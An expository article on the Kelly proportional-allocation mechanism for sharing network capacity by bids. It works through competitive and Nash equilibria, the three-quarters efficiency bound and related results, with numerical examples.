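# Sharing a divisible resource by bids: the Kelly mechanism, demand-function mechanisms and the efficiency lost to strategic bidding

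## Sharing a fixed capacity by bids: the problem and its terms

The Kelly mechanism divides a fixed amount of a divisible resource among people who bid money for it. Each bidder pays their bid and receives a fraction of the resource equal to that bid divided by the total of all bids. Frank Kelly, a mathematician at Cambridge, proposed the rule in 1997 for sharing the capacity of communication networks. Game theorists have studied it ever since, mostly to find out how much value is lost when bidders take into account that their own bids affect the price.

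### What the manager would like to do

A single network link has capacity $C$, and $n$ users each want some of it. A rate $x_i$ on the link is worth an amount of money $v_i(x_i)$ to user $i$, and the function $v_i$ is called the user's valuation. Valuations are increasing, so more capacity is always worth more, and concave, so each further unit adds no more value than the one before it. Concavity suits what network engineers call elastic traffic, as Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004) note in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*. A file transfer is elastic because it just takes longer at a lower rate. A phone call that breaks up completely below some minimum rate is not elastic, so the concavity assumption excludes it.

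The manager of the link wants as much total value out of it as possible:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i v_i(x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i \le C, \quad x_i \ge 0.$$

The welfare of an allocation is the sum of the users' valuations. Payments cancel out because the manager receives whatever the users pay.

The usual argument for adding up the valuations, rather than (say) favouring the worst-off user, relies on side payments. Suppose one division of the link is worth 5 to each of two users, and another is worth 9 to the first and 3 to the second. If they switch from the first division to the other, the first user gains 4 and the second loses 2, so a payment of 3 from the first to the second leaves both better off. Johari (2004), in the doctoral thesis *Efficiency Loss in Market Mechanisms for Resource Allocation*, shows that some such trade exists whenever welfare is below its maximum.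 So if users can pay each other freely, only a welfare-maximising allocation leaves no further change that would benefit everyone.

Johari also sets out the old objection that a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one, but both dollars count equally in the sum. The sum also does not account for fairness. The standard defence is that people spend only a small part of their income on the resource, so money means roughly the same to all of them for this purchase. That is plausible for bandwidth but would be much less so for rent.

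### The optimum and the shadow price

An example with numbers helps here. Let the capacity be 4 and let three users have the valuations

$$v_1(x)=10x-x^2, \qquad v_2(x)=8x-x^2, \qquad v_3(x)=3x.$$

The optimum depends on the users' marginal valuations, meaning the value per unit of a little more capacity. For the three users these are $10-2x$, $8-2x$ and a constant 3. Suppose that under some allocation user 1's marginal valuation is 7 and user 2's is 4. The manager can then move a little capacity from user 2 to user 1 and gain about 3 per unit moved, so the allocation is not optimal. By the same reasoning, all users who receive capacity at the optimum have the same marginal valuation. A user who receives nothing has a marginal valuation at zero no higher than theirs. All the capacity is used, because somebody would always like more of it.

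Written out, with $v_i'$ for the marginal valuation and $\lambda$ for the common value, the conditions are

$$v_i'(x_i)=\lambda \ \text{ if } x_i>0, \qquad v_i'(0)\le\lambda \ \text{ if } x_i=0, \qquad \sum_i x_i=C.$$

Because the valuations are concave, these conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. If no small transfer can improve an allocation, no large rearrangement can improve it either.

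In the example they give $x_1=2.5$, $x_2=1.5$ and $x_3=0$, with $\lambda=5$. User 3 would pay at most 3 per unit for something worth 5 to the others at the margin, and so goes without. Welfare comes to 28.5. Splitting the link into equal thirds would use every bit of the capacity too, and yield only about 24.4. (Engineers sometimes call an allocation efficient if it leaves nothing unused. That is a far weaker demand.)

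The number $\lambda$ also measures the value of a little more capacity. If the capacity rises from 4 to 4.1, the maximum welfare rises from 28.5 to 28.995, which is nearly 5 per unit of added capacity. Economists call $\lambda$, the multiplier on the capacity limit in the optimisation, the shadow price of capacity. It is a "shadow" price because nobody has to charge it. Kelly's approach depends on the fact that if the manager did charge it, each user would buy until their marginal valuation had dropped to $\lambda$, and the amounts they bought would add up to exactly $C$.

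### Why the manager cannot simply solve it

The manager needs the users' valuations to find $\lambda$, but only the users know them. Asking users to report them raises two difficulties.

One problem is that a valuation is a whole curve, with a value for every possible rate. Yang and Hajek (2007), in *VCG-Kelly Mechanisms for Allocation of Divisible Goods*, regard the burden of communicating such curves as prohibitive. The other problem is that users may lie. If user 3 in the example claims that capacity is worth 12 per unit instead of 3, a manager who believes it will give user 3 the entire link, and true welfare will drop from 28.5 to 12. Chremos and Malikopoulos (2022), in *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering*, trace this point to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who argued that people will not report private information truthfully unless the rules give them an incentive to. His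 work started mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that produce good outcomes when participants pursue their own interests.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism removes the incentive to lie. It charges each participant for the loss their presence causes to the others, which makes honesty always a best strategy. But it still requires every user to submit a complete valuation function, as Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026) observe in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*. Johari's thesis reviews proposals by Internet researchers who faced the same trade-off in practice in the 1990s. A flat monthly fee requires no information from users, but does nothing to direct capacity to those who value it most. The "smart market" of Jeffrey MacKie-Mason and Hal Varian, which holds a truth-inducing auction of this type at every network resource,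 would direct capacity well, but each resource would have to carry out a complex computation to decide whom to serve.

### The rule

Kelly's scheme asks each user for a single number. User $i$ sends a bid $w_i \ge 0$, which is the total amount they will pay, and the manager answers with one unit price $p$, the same for everybody. At that price a payment of $w_i$ buys $w_i/p$ units. If the manager insists on handing out the whole link, the purchases have to add up to $C$, and this leaves no choice about the price:

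$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{p}=C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=\frac{\sum_j w_j}{C}, \qquad x_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\,C.$$

So sharing in proportion to payment is the same thing as charging one price that clears the market. (If every bid is zero the formula breaks down, and the rule needs a convention for that case.)

Suppose the link carries 100 megabits per second and three users bid 2 dollars, 1 dollar and 1 dollar. The bids total 4 dollars, so the price is 4 cents per megabit per second. The first user gets 50 megabits per second and the other two get 25 each. Each user pays their bid, and the manager collects the 4 dollars.

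The mechanism was designed to need little communication. Each participant sends the manager one number, and the manager sends back one price. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *Efficiency of Scalar-Parameterized Mechanisms*, treat both features as central requirements for a rule that has to work in a large network. The manager needs only the total of the bids to set the price, and need not know anything about who sent them. Johari's thesis adds a political reason for using a single price. In electricity markets, charging all participants the same price seems fair, which has helped such schemes spread.

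The rule is probably older than its use in networks, and people have come up with it more than once. Economists who study charitable fundraising know it as a raffle. Someone who buys half the tickets in a raffle has a 50% chance of winning the prize, while under this rule they get half the prize. Computer scientists used it to divide processor time under the name "proportional share". Many recent papers call it the proportional allocation mechanism.

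### Two kinds of bidder

A bidder's payoff is $v_i(x_i)-w_i$, the monetary value of what they receive minus what they pay. The outcome depends on what bidders believe about the price when they choose $w_i$.

A price taker treats $p$ as fixed and picks the bid that maximises

$$v_i\!\left(\frac{w_i}{p}\right)-w_i.$$

A price-anticipating bidder knows that $p$ is the sum of the bids divided by $C$, and that their own bid is part of the sum. Writing $W_{-i}$ for the total that the others bid, such a bidder maximises

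$$v_i\!\left(\frac{w_i}{w_i+W_{-i}}\,C\right)-w_i.$$

The difference is clear with the bids of 2, 1 and 1. Suppose the first user considers doubling their bid to 4 dollars. As a price taker, they expect to get the full 100 megabits per second at 4 cents per unit. In fact the total rises to 6 dollars and the price to 6 cents, so the user gets about 67, which is a third more capacity for twice the payment. A bidder who anticipates this has less reason to raise the bid, and the more of the link they already hold, the more their own bid pushes up the price they pay.

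Definitions of a price taker vary slightly. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (2026) describes price takers as users unaware of the allocation rule, but a user who understands the rule perfectly will behave in almost the same way if their bid is a tiny part of the total.

If all bidders are price takers, bidding can settle at a competitive equilibrium, where each bidder is content with their bid at the going price and demand equals capacity. Kelly proved that this equilibrium maximises welfare. Price-anticipating bidders are playing a game, since each one's payoff depends on what the others bid. The relevant equilibrium is then a Nash equilibrium, a set of bids from which no bidder can gain by changing their own bid alone. Johari points out that bidders can recognise one without knowing each other's valuations. The price times the capacity is the sum of all bids, so a bidder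 can subtract their own bid to get the sum of the others' bids, $W_{-i}$, which is enough to check whether another bid would have done better. The definition does not explain how bidders reach an equilibrium.

### Measuring the loss

The efficiency ratio is the welfare at an equilibrium divided by the greatest welfare the capacity allows. A ratio of 1 means that strategic behaviour loses no welfare. If bidding in the three-user example ended in equal thirds, the ratio would be 24.4 divided by 28.5, or about 0.86.

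That is a figure for one set of users. A manager who does not know the valuations would prefer a guarantee that covers all of them, and computer scientists supplied the concept. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case equilibria*, proposed judging a system by the ratio between its worst Nash equilibrium and the social optimum. By their 2009 journal version of *Worst-case equilibria* the ratio had the name everyone now uses, the price of anarchy. For welfare, the common convention puts the optimum on top. Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang (2015), in *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources*, write it as

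$$\text{price of anarchy}=\max_{\text{instances}}\ \max_{\text{equilibria}}\ \frac{\text{greatest feasible welfare}}{\text{welfare at the equilibrium}},$$

where an instance is any number of users with any valuations of the permitted kind. The price of anarchy is therefore never below 1, and it is the reciprocal of the worst efficiency ratio.

### From Kelly to the three-quarters bound

Kelly's 1997 paper, *Charging and rate control for elastic traffic*, assumed that bidders were price takers. Robinson (2004), in *The Price of Anarchy*, describes how researchers came to study bidders who anticipate their effect on the price. Ramesh Johari had worked with Kelly at Cambridge before becoming a graduate student at MIT, where in 2001 he heard Éva Tardos lecture on how much selfish drivers can slow down a road network. In 2002 Bruce Hajek and Ganesh Gopalakrishnan showed that Kelly's rule with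 price-anticipating bidders has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and presented the result at a meeting that Johari and his adviser John Tsitsiklis attended. Some time later Johari was stuck on his thesis and had to prepare a seminar talk. He remembered Tardos's lecture and wondered whether he could work out the same kind of ratio for Kelly's rule.

Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that welfare at the Nash equilibrium is always at least three quarters of the maximum. They submitted their paper in May 2003 and published it in August 2004.

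This result appears in several equivalent forms. Johari and Tsitsiklis state it as a ratio of 3/4 and as an efficiency loss of 25%, and they call the 25% the price of anarchy. Christodoulou and colleagues use that term for the inverse ratio, 4/3. Johari and Tsitsiklis also use "utility" for the valuation $v_i$, whereas Christodoulou and colleagues use it for the payoff after payment.

Tardos and Tim Roughgarden had also found the figure 4/3, for road networks in which delay grows linearly with traffic. There it means that total travel time can be a third above the optimum, whereas for welfare it means that a quarter can be lost. In *A Game Theoretic View of Efficiency Loss in Resource Allocation*, Johari and Tsitsiklis doubt that the two games are really connected. Their bound holds even when valuations are nonlinear, but the loss from selfish routing can be arbitrarily large when delays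 are nonlinear.

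## Bidders who take the price as given

Kelly's efficiency result is about bidders who treat the price as fixed. On a single link, a competitive equilibrium consists of bids $w_1,\dots,w_n\ge 0$ and a price $p>0$ with two properties. No user would prefer a different bid at that price:

$$v_i\!\left(\frac{w_i}{p}\right)-w_i \;\ge\; v_i\!\left(\frac{w}{p}\right)-w \quad\text{for every } w\ge 0 \text{ and every } i,$$

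and the price is the one the manager will actually charge once these bids come in, $p=\sum_i w_i/C$.

The three users from before share a capacity of 4 and have marginal valuations $10-2x$, $8-2x$ and 3. If they expect a price of 5, user 1 wants 2.5 units and bids 12.5, user 2 wants 1.5 units and bids 7.5, and user 3 bids nothing. The bids total 20, so the price is 20/4 = 5, as the users expected. If they expected a price of 4 instead, users 1 and 2 would want 3 and 2 units and bid 12 and 8. Those bids also total 20, so the manager would charge 5 rather than 4, and both users would get less than they had planned for.

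The equilibrium amounts, 2.5, 1.5 and 0, are exactly the welfare-maximising ones. Kelly proved that this is no accident.

### Why price takers reach the optimum

If every valuation is concave, strictly increasing and continuously differentiable, then a competitive equilibrium exists, its price is unique, and its allocation maximises welfare. If the valuations are strictly concave, the bids are also unique. Johari and Tsitsiklis prove this by comparing the conditions for each user's optimal bid with the conditions for a welfare-maximising allocation.

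Start with a user who faces a fixed price $p$. One more dollar buys $1/p$ units, and those units are worth about $v_i'(x_i)/p$ dollars. The user gains by raising the bid as long as that is more than a dollar, which means as long as $v_i'(x_i)>p$. So the best bid satisfies

$$v_i'(x_i)=p \ \text{ if } x_i>0, \qquad v_i'(0)\le p \ \text{ if } x_i=0.$$

Because $v_i$ is concave, the payoff is concave in the bid, so any bid that meets these conditions maximises it. The manager sets the price so that the purchases use up the link, $\sum_i x_i=C$. Together with the bidders' conditions, this gives the optimality conditions of the manager's problem, with $p$ in place of the shadow price $\lambda$. Any competitive equilibrium therefore maximises welfare.

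The same argument in reverse shows that an equilibrium exists. The manager's problem has a solution because welfare is a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of allocations. The solution has a shadow price $\lambda$, which is positive because somebody holds capacity and would still value more of it. If each user bids $w_i=\lambda x_i$, the bids add up to $\lambda C$, so the manager charges $\lambda$, and at that price nobody wants to change their bid.

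It remains to show that the price is unique. Suppose two different prices both worked. Anyone who buys at the higher price has a marginal valuation equal to that price. At the lower price their marginal valuation must be lower, so by concavity they buy strictly more. The total bought would then be larger at the lower price, which is a contradiction because the total is $C$ at both prices.

Johari presents Kelly's theorem as a case of the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, which is much more general. In Kelly's version, one number per user is enough. User 1's true demand at price $p$ is $(10-p)/2$, and a bid of 12.5 amounts to submitting a different curve, $12.5/p$. The two curves differ slightly at a price of 4 (3 units against 3.125), but both give 2.5 units at a price of 5. The manager uses the submitted curve only at the price that clears the market, so it only has to match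 true demand there.

The theorem can fail for traffic that isn't elastic, such as phone calls. Suppose two callers share a link of capacity 1, and each values 0.6 units or more at 1 dollar and anything less at nothing. At any price below 5/3, both want 0.6 units, but the link can't carry 1.2. At any price above 5/3, neither wants to call. At exactly 5/3, each is indifferent between bidding 1 dollar and bidding nothing, but the bids then total 0, 1 or 2 dollars, so the manager's price can't be 5/3. There is therefore no competitive equilibrium, even though serving one caller would clearly be the best allocation.

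### One payment for a whole route

Kelly designed his scheme for networks, where a user's data may have to cross several links, each with its own capacity. He still asked each user for only one number, a total payment $w_i$. The network sets a price $\mu_j$ for each link $j$, and the user's rate is the payment divided by the sum of the prices along the route:

$$x_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in \text{route } i}\mu_j}.$$

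The prices must keep the traffic on every link within its capacity, and a link with spare capacity has a price of zero. In Johari's version, users may also have a choice of routes, and they send data only along the cheapest.

It isn't obvious that suitable prices exist, or that they lead to a single answer. Kelly proved that the rates are unique (a user who bids zero gets zero) and that they solve an optimisation problem:

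$$\text{maximise } \sum_i w_i\log x_i \quad\text{subject to the capacity of every link.}$$

The logarithm is used because the derivative of $w_i\log x_i$ is $w_i/x_i$, which at the maximum equals the sum of the shadow prices of the links that user $i$'s data cross. Rearranging gives the formula for the rate, with the shadow prices as the link prices. With only one link, this reduces to the familiar solution in which each user's share is proportional to their bid.

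Kelly's name for this kind of allocation is proportionally fair. Feasible rates $x_i$ are proportionally fair, with weights $w_i$, if every other feasible set of rates $y_i$ satisfies

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{y_i-x_i}{x_i}\le 0.$$

For any change from $x$, the sum of everyone's percentage gains and losses, weighted by what they pay, is never positive. This is equivalent to $x$ maximising $\sum_i w_i\log x_i$, because the left-hand side is the rate at which that objective starts to change as the allocation moves from $x$ towards $y$. Since the objective is concave, $x$ is a maximum if the objective doesn't start to increase in any direction.

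For example, suppose two links of capacity 1 are joined end to end. One user sends data across both, each link also carries one local user, and each of the three users pays 1 dollar. The proportionally fair rates are 1/3 for the long-distance user and 2/3 for each local user. Each link costs 1.5 dollars per unit, so the long-distance user pays 3 dollars per unit. Giving everyone a rate of 1/2 would raise the long-distance user's rate by 50% and cut each local user's by 25%, so the percentage changes sum to zero. Total traffic is 5/3 under proportional fairness, compared with 3/2 under equal rates and 2 if the long-distance user is shut out. Proportional fairness falls between these two alternatives, charging more per unit for the longer route but still serving it.

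The fairness is relative to payment, though. A user who pays twice as much counts twice as much, regardless of why anyone paid little.

With price takers, the network also reaches the welfare optimum. A user who faces a total route price $q_i$ buys until $v_i'(x_i)=q_i$, and so pays $w_i=x_iv_i'(x_i)$. The slope of the function the network maximises, $w_i/x_i$, therefore equals $v_i'(x_i)$, the slope of the user's true valuation. The allocation satisfies the same optimality conditions as one chosen by a manager who knows all the valuations, even though the network has no information about them. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, later designed algorithms that steer transmission rates towards a proportionally fair optimum.

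### What one bidder can gain by looking ahead

All of this depends on users ignoring their effect on the price. To see how much they lose by doing so, suppose two users with valuations $v_1(x)=x$ and $v_2(x)=x/2$ share a link of capacity 1. The best allocation gives the whole link to user 1, for a welfare of 1.

The competitive price has to be 1. Below that, user 1 would want to buy without limit, and above it nobody would buy anything. At a price of 1, user 2 would lose 50 cents on every dollar bid, so user 2 bids zero. User 1 breaks even on every unit, so all bids are equally good for user 1, but only a bid of 1 clears the market. User 1 therefore gets the whole link, pays 1 for it, and has a payoff of zero.

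Now suppose user 1 realises that nobody else is bidding. A bid of 0.01 still wins the whole link, since it is the only bid, and the payoff rises from 0 to 0.99. A bid of 0.001 would do even better. User 1 has no best bid while user 2 stays out, because a smaller positive bid is always better but a bid of zero gets nothing. Johari and Tsitsiklis make this point with a link that has only one user.

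If user 1 bids less than 0.5, the price falls below the 0.5 per unit that capacity is worth to user 2, so user 2 can gain by bidding a small amount. If both users account for how their bids change the price, the bidding settles with user 1 getting two thirds of the link.

This example is a bit extreme, because user 1 starts out with no active rival. The three-user link is more typical. At the competitive equilibrium there, user 1 bids 12.5, user 2 bids 7.5, and user 1's payoff is 6.25. Suppose user 1 cuts the bid to 6.3. A price taker would expect to get 1.26 units at the old price of 5, and the payoff to fall to about 4.7. In fact the price drops to 3.45, so user 1 gets about 1.83 units and the payoff rises to about 8.6.

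The size of the price taker's mistake follows from the allocation rule. A price taker thinks one more dollar buys $1/p$ units. In fact it buys

$$\frac{1}{p}\left(1-\frac{x_i}{C}\right)$$

units, because it also raises the price. For somebody with 1% of the link, the correction is 1%, which is hardly worth thinking about. User 1 in the three-user example holds 62.5% of the link, so an extra dollar buys only 37.5% of what a price taker would expect.

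### When price taking is a reasonable assumption

The size of each user's share is therefore what matters. Johari gives the standard argument for price taking in communication networks, which is that the number of end users is enormous and each competes for a small fraction of the capacity. He supports it with a theorem showing that, even when everyone anticipates the price, the efficiency ratio tends to 1 as the number of users grows, provided that marginal valuations stay below some fixed ceiling and each user's equilibrium share shrinks to zero. The condition on shares is needed because one user can take a large share even when there are many users. If one of ten thousand users takes half the capacity of a link, that user still has a strong reason to hold back.

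Users who see only a price might also take it as given because they do not know how their bids affect it. This assumption seems reasonable for somebody downloading a file at home, but it is weak for large users. Johari points out that a large enough user may be able to learn exactly how prices respond by varying their bids, and software could do this for them.

The market may not have many small users. If the network sells capacity only in bulk, the bidders will be a few service providers rather than millions of households. Electricity markets have a similar problem on the selling side, since only a few firms typically compete at any one point in a regional grid.

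Johari and Tsitsiklis call price taking a fundamental assumption of Kelly's model, and they drop it to find out whether the network then performs much worse. They reason that a system strangers will use should hold up when those strangers act selfishly. In their 2009 paper, they say more bluntly that Kelly's analysis assumes users who are "not fully rational". This description is fair for a user with half the link, though a little harsh for small users.

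The assumption matters even more in the network version. Under Kelly's one-payment scheme, a fully rational user would have to work out how changing their own payment leads the network to redistribute everyone else's payments among the links. Johari reports that Hajek and Yang analysed this game and found that it may have no Nash equilibrium. When equilibria do exist, the share of welfare lost can be arbitrarily close to 100%. Johari and Tsitsiklis got an efficiency guarantee for networks only by changing the scheme so that users bid separately for each link.

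## Bidders who foresee their effect on the price

As the previous section noted, an extra dollar buys a price-anticipating bidder less than the going price suggests. To derive the exact amount, write $W$ for the sum of all bids, so that $x_i=w_iC/W$ and $p=W/C$. Differentiating the allocation with respect to the bid gives

$$\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial w_i}=\frac{C}{W}-\frac{w_iC}{W^2}=\frac{1}{p}\left(1-\frac{x_i}{C}\right).$$

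The bidder gains from bidding more as long as the capacity that an extra dollar buys is worth more than a dollar. The best bid therefore satisfies

$$v_i'(x_i)\left(1-\frac{x_i}{C}\right)=p \ \text{ if } x_i>0, \qquad v_i'(0)\le p \ \text{ if } x_i=0.$$

A price taker's condition is the same but without the factor $1-x_i/C$. For a strategic bidder with half the link, this factor is $1/2$, so the bidder stops buying when another unit is still worth twice the price to them.

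This also causes the welfare loss. At the optimum, all users who receive capacity have the same marginal valuation. At a Nash equilibrium, a user's marginal valuation is $p/(1-x_i/C)$, which is higher for users with larger shares. Moving a little capacity from a small holder to a large one would raise welfare, but the large holder doesn't want to bid for it. No welfare is lost if all the shares are equal, as they are when the users are identical.

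Hajek (2002), in *Do Greedy Autonomous Systems Make for a Sensible Internet?*, calls the price taker's choice a "flash response" and the price-anticipating bidder's choice a "considered response". He was modelling Internet providers that buy capacity from larger providers. He thought that many real users would not bother to game the system, but that flash responses could misrepresent the incentives in a large network. A considered response also takes more information. A price taker can tell whether to bid more or less from the price and their own bid, but a price-anticipating bidder also needs to know the capacity, because the factor depends on their share of it.

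### Two users with slopes 1 and 1/2

Take the two users from the previous section, with $v_1(x)=x$, $v_2(x)=x/2$ and a link of capacity 1. If both receive something, the conditions are

$$1-x_1=p, \qquad \tfrac12(1-x_2)=p, \qquad x_1+x_2=1.$$

Since $1-x_1=x_2$ and $1-x_2=x_1$, the first two equations give $x_2=x_1/2$. The shares are therefore 2/3 and 1/3, the price is 1/3, and the bids are 2/9 and 1/9.

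If user 2 bids 1/9, user 1's payoff from a bid of $w$ is $w/(w+\tfrac19)-w$. A bid of 2/9 gives 0.444, compared with 0.389 for a bid of 1/9 and 0.417 for a bid of 1/3. The payoff is highest where $\tfrac19/(w+\tfrac19)^2=1$, so the two bids total 1/3 and user 1 bids 2/9. The same calculation for user 2, with user 1's bid held at 2/9, gives a bid of 1/9.

| | Price takers | Price-anticipating bidders |
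|---|---|---|
| Shares | 1 and 0 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| Price, which is also the revenue | 1 | 1/3 |
| Payoffs | 0 and 0 | 4/9 and 1/18 |
| Welfare | 1 | 5/6 |

The manager's revenue falls by 2/3. Of this, 1/2 goes to the two users as higher payoffs, and the remaining 1/6 is the welfare lost by giving a third of the link to the user who values it less.

Johari solves the example for any two slopes $\alpha_1>\alpha_2$. The shares are proportional to the slopes, and the price is $\alpha_1\alpha_2/(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$. The efficiency ratio is lowest, at about 0.83, when user 2's slope is about 0.41 times user 1's. This is only slightly worse than the ratio in the example here. The ratio falls towards 3/4 only with more users.

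### Why there is exactly one equilibrium

Hajek and Gopalakrishnan's theorem covers any link with two or more bidders whose valuations are concave, strictly increasing and continuously differentiable. The game then has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Johari and Tsitsiklis give a proof that closely follows their proof of Kelly's theorem for price takers. The idea is to look for modified valuations $\hat v_i$ under which the Nash condition becomes an ordinary price taker's condition. The slope of $\hat v_i$ then has to be $v_i'(x)(1-x/C)$, and integrating this gives, up to a constant,

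$$\hat v_i(x)=\left(1-\frac{x}{C}\right)v_i(x)+\frac{x}{C}\left(\frac1x\int_0^x v_i(z)\,dz\right).$$

The second bracket is the average of the user's valuation over all amounts between 0 and $x$. So $\hat v_i$ is a weighted average of the true value of $x$ and the second bracket, and the weight on the second bracket is the user's share of the link. If the share is tiny, the modified valuation is almost the true one. For $v(x)=x$ and $C=1$, the modified valuation is $x-x^2/2$, so the whole link counts for half its true value.

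The equilibrium allocation is the one that maximises $\sum_i\hat v_i(x_i)$ within the capacity. The proof goes as follows.

At any equilibrium, at least two users make positive bids. If only one did, that user could lower the bid and still receive the whole link, and if nobody did, any user could get the whole link with a tiny bid.

If at least one other user bids, a user's payoff is strictly concave in their own bid, because each extra dollar buys less capacity than the last and each extra unit of capacity is worth no more to the user than the last. The condition at the start of this section is therefore necessary and sufficient for a best bid.

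The modified valuations are strictly concave, even when the true valuations are linear, because $v_i'(x)$ never rises and $1-x/C$ strictly falls. The sum of the modified valuations therefore has a single maximiser on the feasible set. At that maximiser, the modified valuations of all users who receive capacity have the same slope, which serves as the price $p$.

If each user bids $w_i=px_i$, where the shares $x_i$ are those of the maximiser, the bids satisfy the Nash conditions as long as no user gets the whole link. No user does, because that user's modified slope would be zero while everyone else's slope at zero would be positive, so moving a little capacity to another user would increase the sum. Conversely, the shares at any Nash equilibrium satisfy the conditions for maximising the sum. Since there is only one maximiser, there is only one equilibrium.

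Caragiannis and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for any concave valuations, but their proof that it is unique also requires the valuations to be increasing and differentiable. If valuations have a kink, there can be more than one equilibrium. Suppose two users share a link of capacity 1, and each values capacity at 2 per unit up to half the link and at 1 per unit beyond that. Each user getting half is an equilibrium at any price between 0.5 and 1, so a range of bids is possible in equilibrium, though they all lead to the same shares.

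Concavity matters more, and it can fail when bidders resell what they buy. Hajek gives an example of a provider with some customers who place a high value on a small amount of capacity and others who would take a lot at a low price. The provider's profit has more than one peak as its capacity grows. When two such providers bid against each other for capacity from a larger network, the game has several Nash equilibria.

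### The sum of modified valuations is not a potential function

A potential function is a single function of all the bids that rises whenever one bidder changes their own bid to their advantage and falls whenever they change it to their disadvantage. If a game has one, bidders who keep improving their own payoffs all increase the same function. Johari and Tsitsiklis point out that $\sum_i\hat v_i(x_i)$ is not a potential function, even though the equilibrium maximizes it.

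The two-user example shows why. If both equilibrium bids are doubled, to 4/9 and 2/9, the shares are still 2/3 and 1/3. The sum of modified valuations is therefore still at its maximum, and any change in one user's bid must lower it. But user 1 can raise their payoff from 0.22 to 0.28 by cutting their bid to about 0.25, even though this lowers the sum.

The sum depends on the bids only through the shares, so it cannot register that everyone is overpaying. It finds the equilibrium, but on its own it gives no assurance that bidders will get there. (Caragiannis and colleagues do call their version of this sum a potential function, but they use it only to locate the equilibrium.)

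### Lower prices, and usually happier bidders

The Nash equilibrium price is always below the competitive price. At any given price, a price-anticipating user who buys at all wants strictly less than a price taker with the same valuation, except that the two may want the same amount if the valuation is linear and the price taker is indifferent about how much to buy. Johari uses this to prove the result by contradiction. If the Nash price were at least as high as the competitive price, everyone who receives capacity would receive less than at the optimum, and the purchases could not add up to $C$. Because the Nash price is lower, everyone who receives capacity at the optimum also receives some at the Nash equilibrium, and others may too.

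On the link of capacity 4 with three users, whose marginal valuations are $10-2x$, $8-2x$ and 3, the Nash condition determines how much each user takes at each price, and these amounts add up to 4 only at a price of about 2.79. The shares are then about 2.08, 1.64 and 0.28, compared with 2.5, 1.5 and 0 at the optimum. User 3, who was priced out at the competitive price of 5, now buys a little. Welfare is 27.75 instead of 28.5, a loss of under 3%, while revenue drops from 20 to about 11.2. All three users are better off than they were as price takers.

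Johari notes that some bidders can end up worse off when everyone anticipates the price, since the others' market power can undo the advantage of their own. Suppose user 1 has the marginal valuation $10-9x$ on a link of capacity 1, and a thousand small users each value capacity at 1 per unit. If everyone takes the price as given, user 1 gets the whole link at a price of 1 and has a payoff of 4.5. If everyone anticipates their effect on the price, user 1 bids less to keep the price down, but the small users bid it back up almost to 1. User 1 ends up with about 72% of the link and a payoff of about 4.14.

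The manager loses more revenue when there is less competition. With $n$ identical users of slope 1, the price is $1-1/n$, so with many users the manager loses almost nothing. With two users of slopes 1 and $\varepsilon$, the price is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, and nearly all the revenue disappears as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

For linear valuations, Johari proves that the price is at least half the second-highest slope. If it were lower, the user with that slope would hold more than half the link and the user with the highest slope would hold at least as much, so their shares would exceed the whole link. A Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder takes the whole link and pays the second-highest bid, would raise the second-highest slope times the capacity. The Kelly mechanism therefore raises at least half as much revenue.

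When valuations are linear, a manager who withholds capacity to make it scarce lowers the revenue. The equilibrium price depends on the slopes of the valuations and not on the capacity, so revenue falls in proportion to the amount withheld. Johari leaves the case of curved valuations open.

### A link with only one bidder

The theorem requires at least two bidders. A lone bidder, like user 1 in the previous section while user 2 stayed out, receives the whole resource for any positive bid and nothing for a bid of zero. There is no equilibrium because the bidder can always do better by lowering a positive bid or by raising a bid of zero slightly.

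In practice this hardly matters on a single link, because the lone bidder would bid one cent, the smallest unit of money. It matters more in networks, where the same jump can rule out an equilibrium on links with spare capacity, even with many users.

Some earlier results avoided the jump by changing the rules slightly. Johari and Tsitsiklis credit Richard La and Venkat Anantharam with the first result for general valuations, in 2000. La and Anantharam required every bid to lie between a positive minimum and a finite maximum, and showed that exactly one equilibrium then exists. Rajiv Maheswaran and Tamer Basar added a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the sum of the bids, so that user $i$ receives the fraction $w_i/(\sum_j w_j+\varepsilon)$ of the link. This is equivalent to adding a bidder who always bids $\varepsilon$ and discards their share. A lone user with $v(x)=x$, a link of capacity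 1 and $\varepsilon=0.01$ now has a best bid, 0.09, which wins 90% of the link.

Maheswaran and Basar proved that their version has a unique equilibrium, a result that also appears in Maheswaran's 2003 thesis, *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Agent-Mediated Resource Allocation*. Letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero shows that the original game has an equilibrium, but not that it has only one. For linear valuations, Gibbens and Kelly (1999) had already shown in *Resource pricing and the evolution of congestion control* that there is exactly one equilibrium.

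### Raffles, contests and Bitcoin miners

With linear valuations $v_i(x)=\alpha_ix$ and a capacity of 1, bidder $i$'s payoff is

$$\alpha_i\,\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}-w_i.$$

Economists call this game a Tullock contest. Gordon Tullock introduced it in two papers, which *One Node, Two Roles* (2026) dates to 1975 and 1980. Contestants compete for one indivisible prize, worth $\alpha_i$ to contestant $i$. As *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026) defines it, each contestant wins with a probability proportional to their bid, and everyone pays their bid whether they win or not, as in a raffle. A contestant who cares only about the average outcome has exactly the payoff above, with the probability of winning in place of the share of the link.

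Hajek illustrates the game with a "cash giveaway", in which a bank splits 10 dollars among the players in proportion to what they pay in. With three players, each pays in about 2.22 dollars and gets back 3.33, and the bank recovers 6.67 of its 10 dollars. With $n$ players it recovers the fraction $(n-1)/n$.

The equivalence holds only for linear valuations. If a user's valuation is strictly concave and starts at zero, half the link is worth more than a 50% chance of getting all of it.

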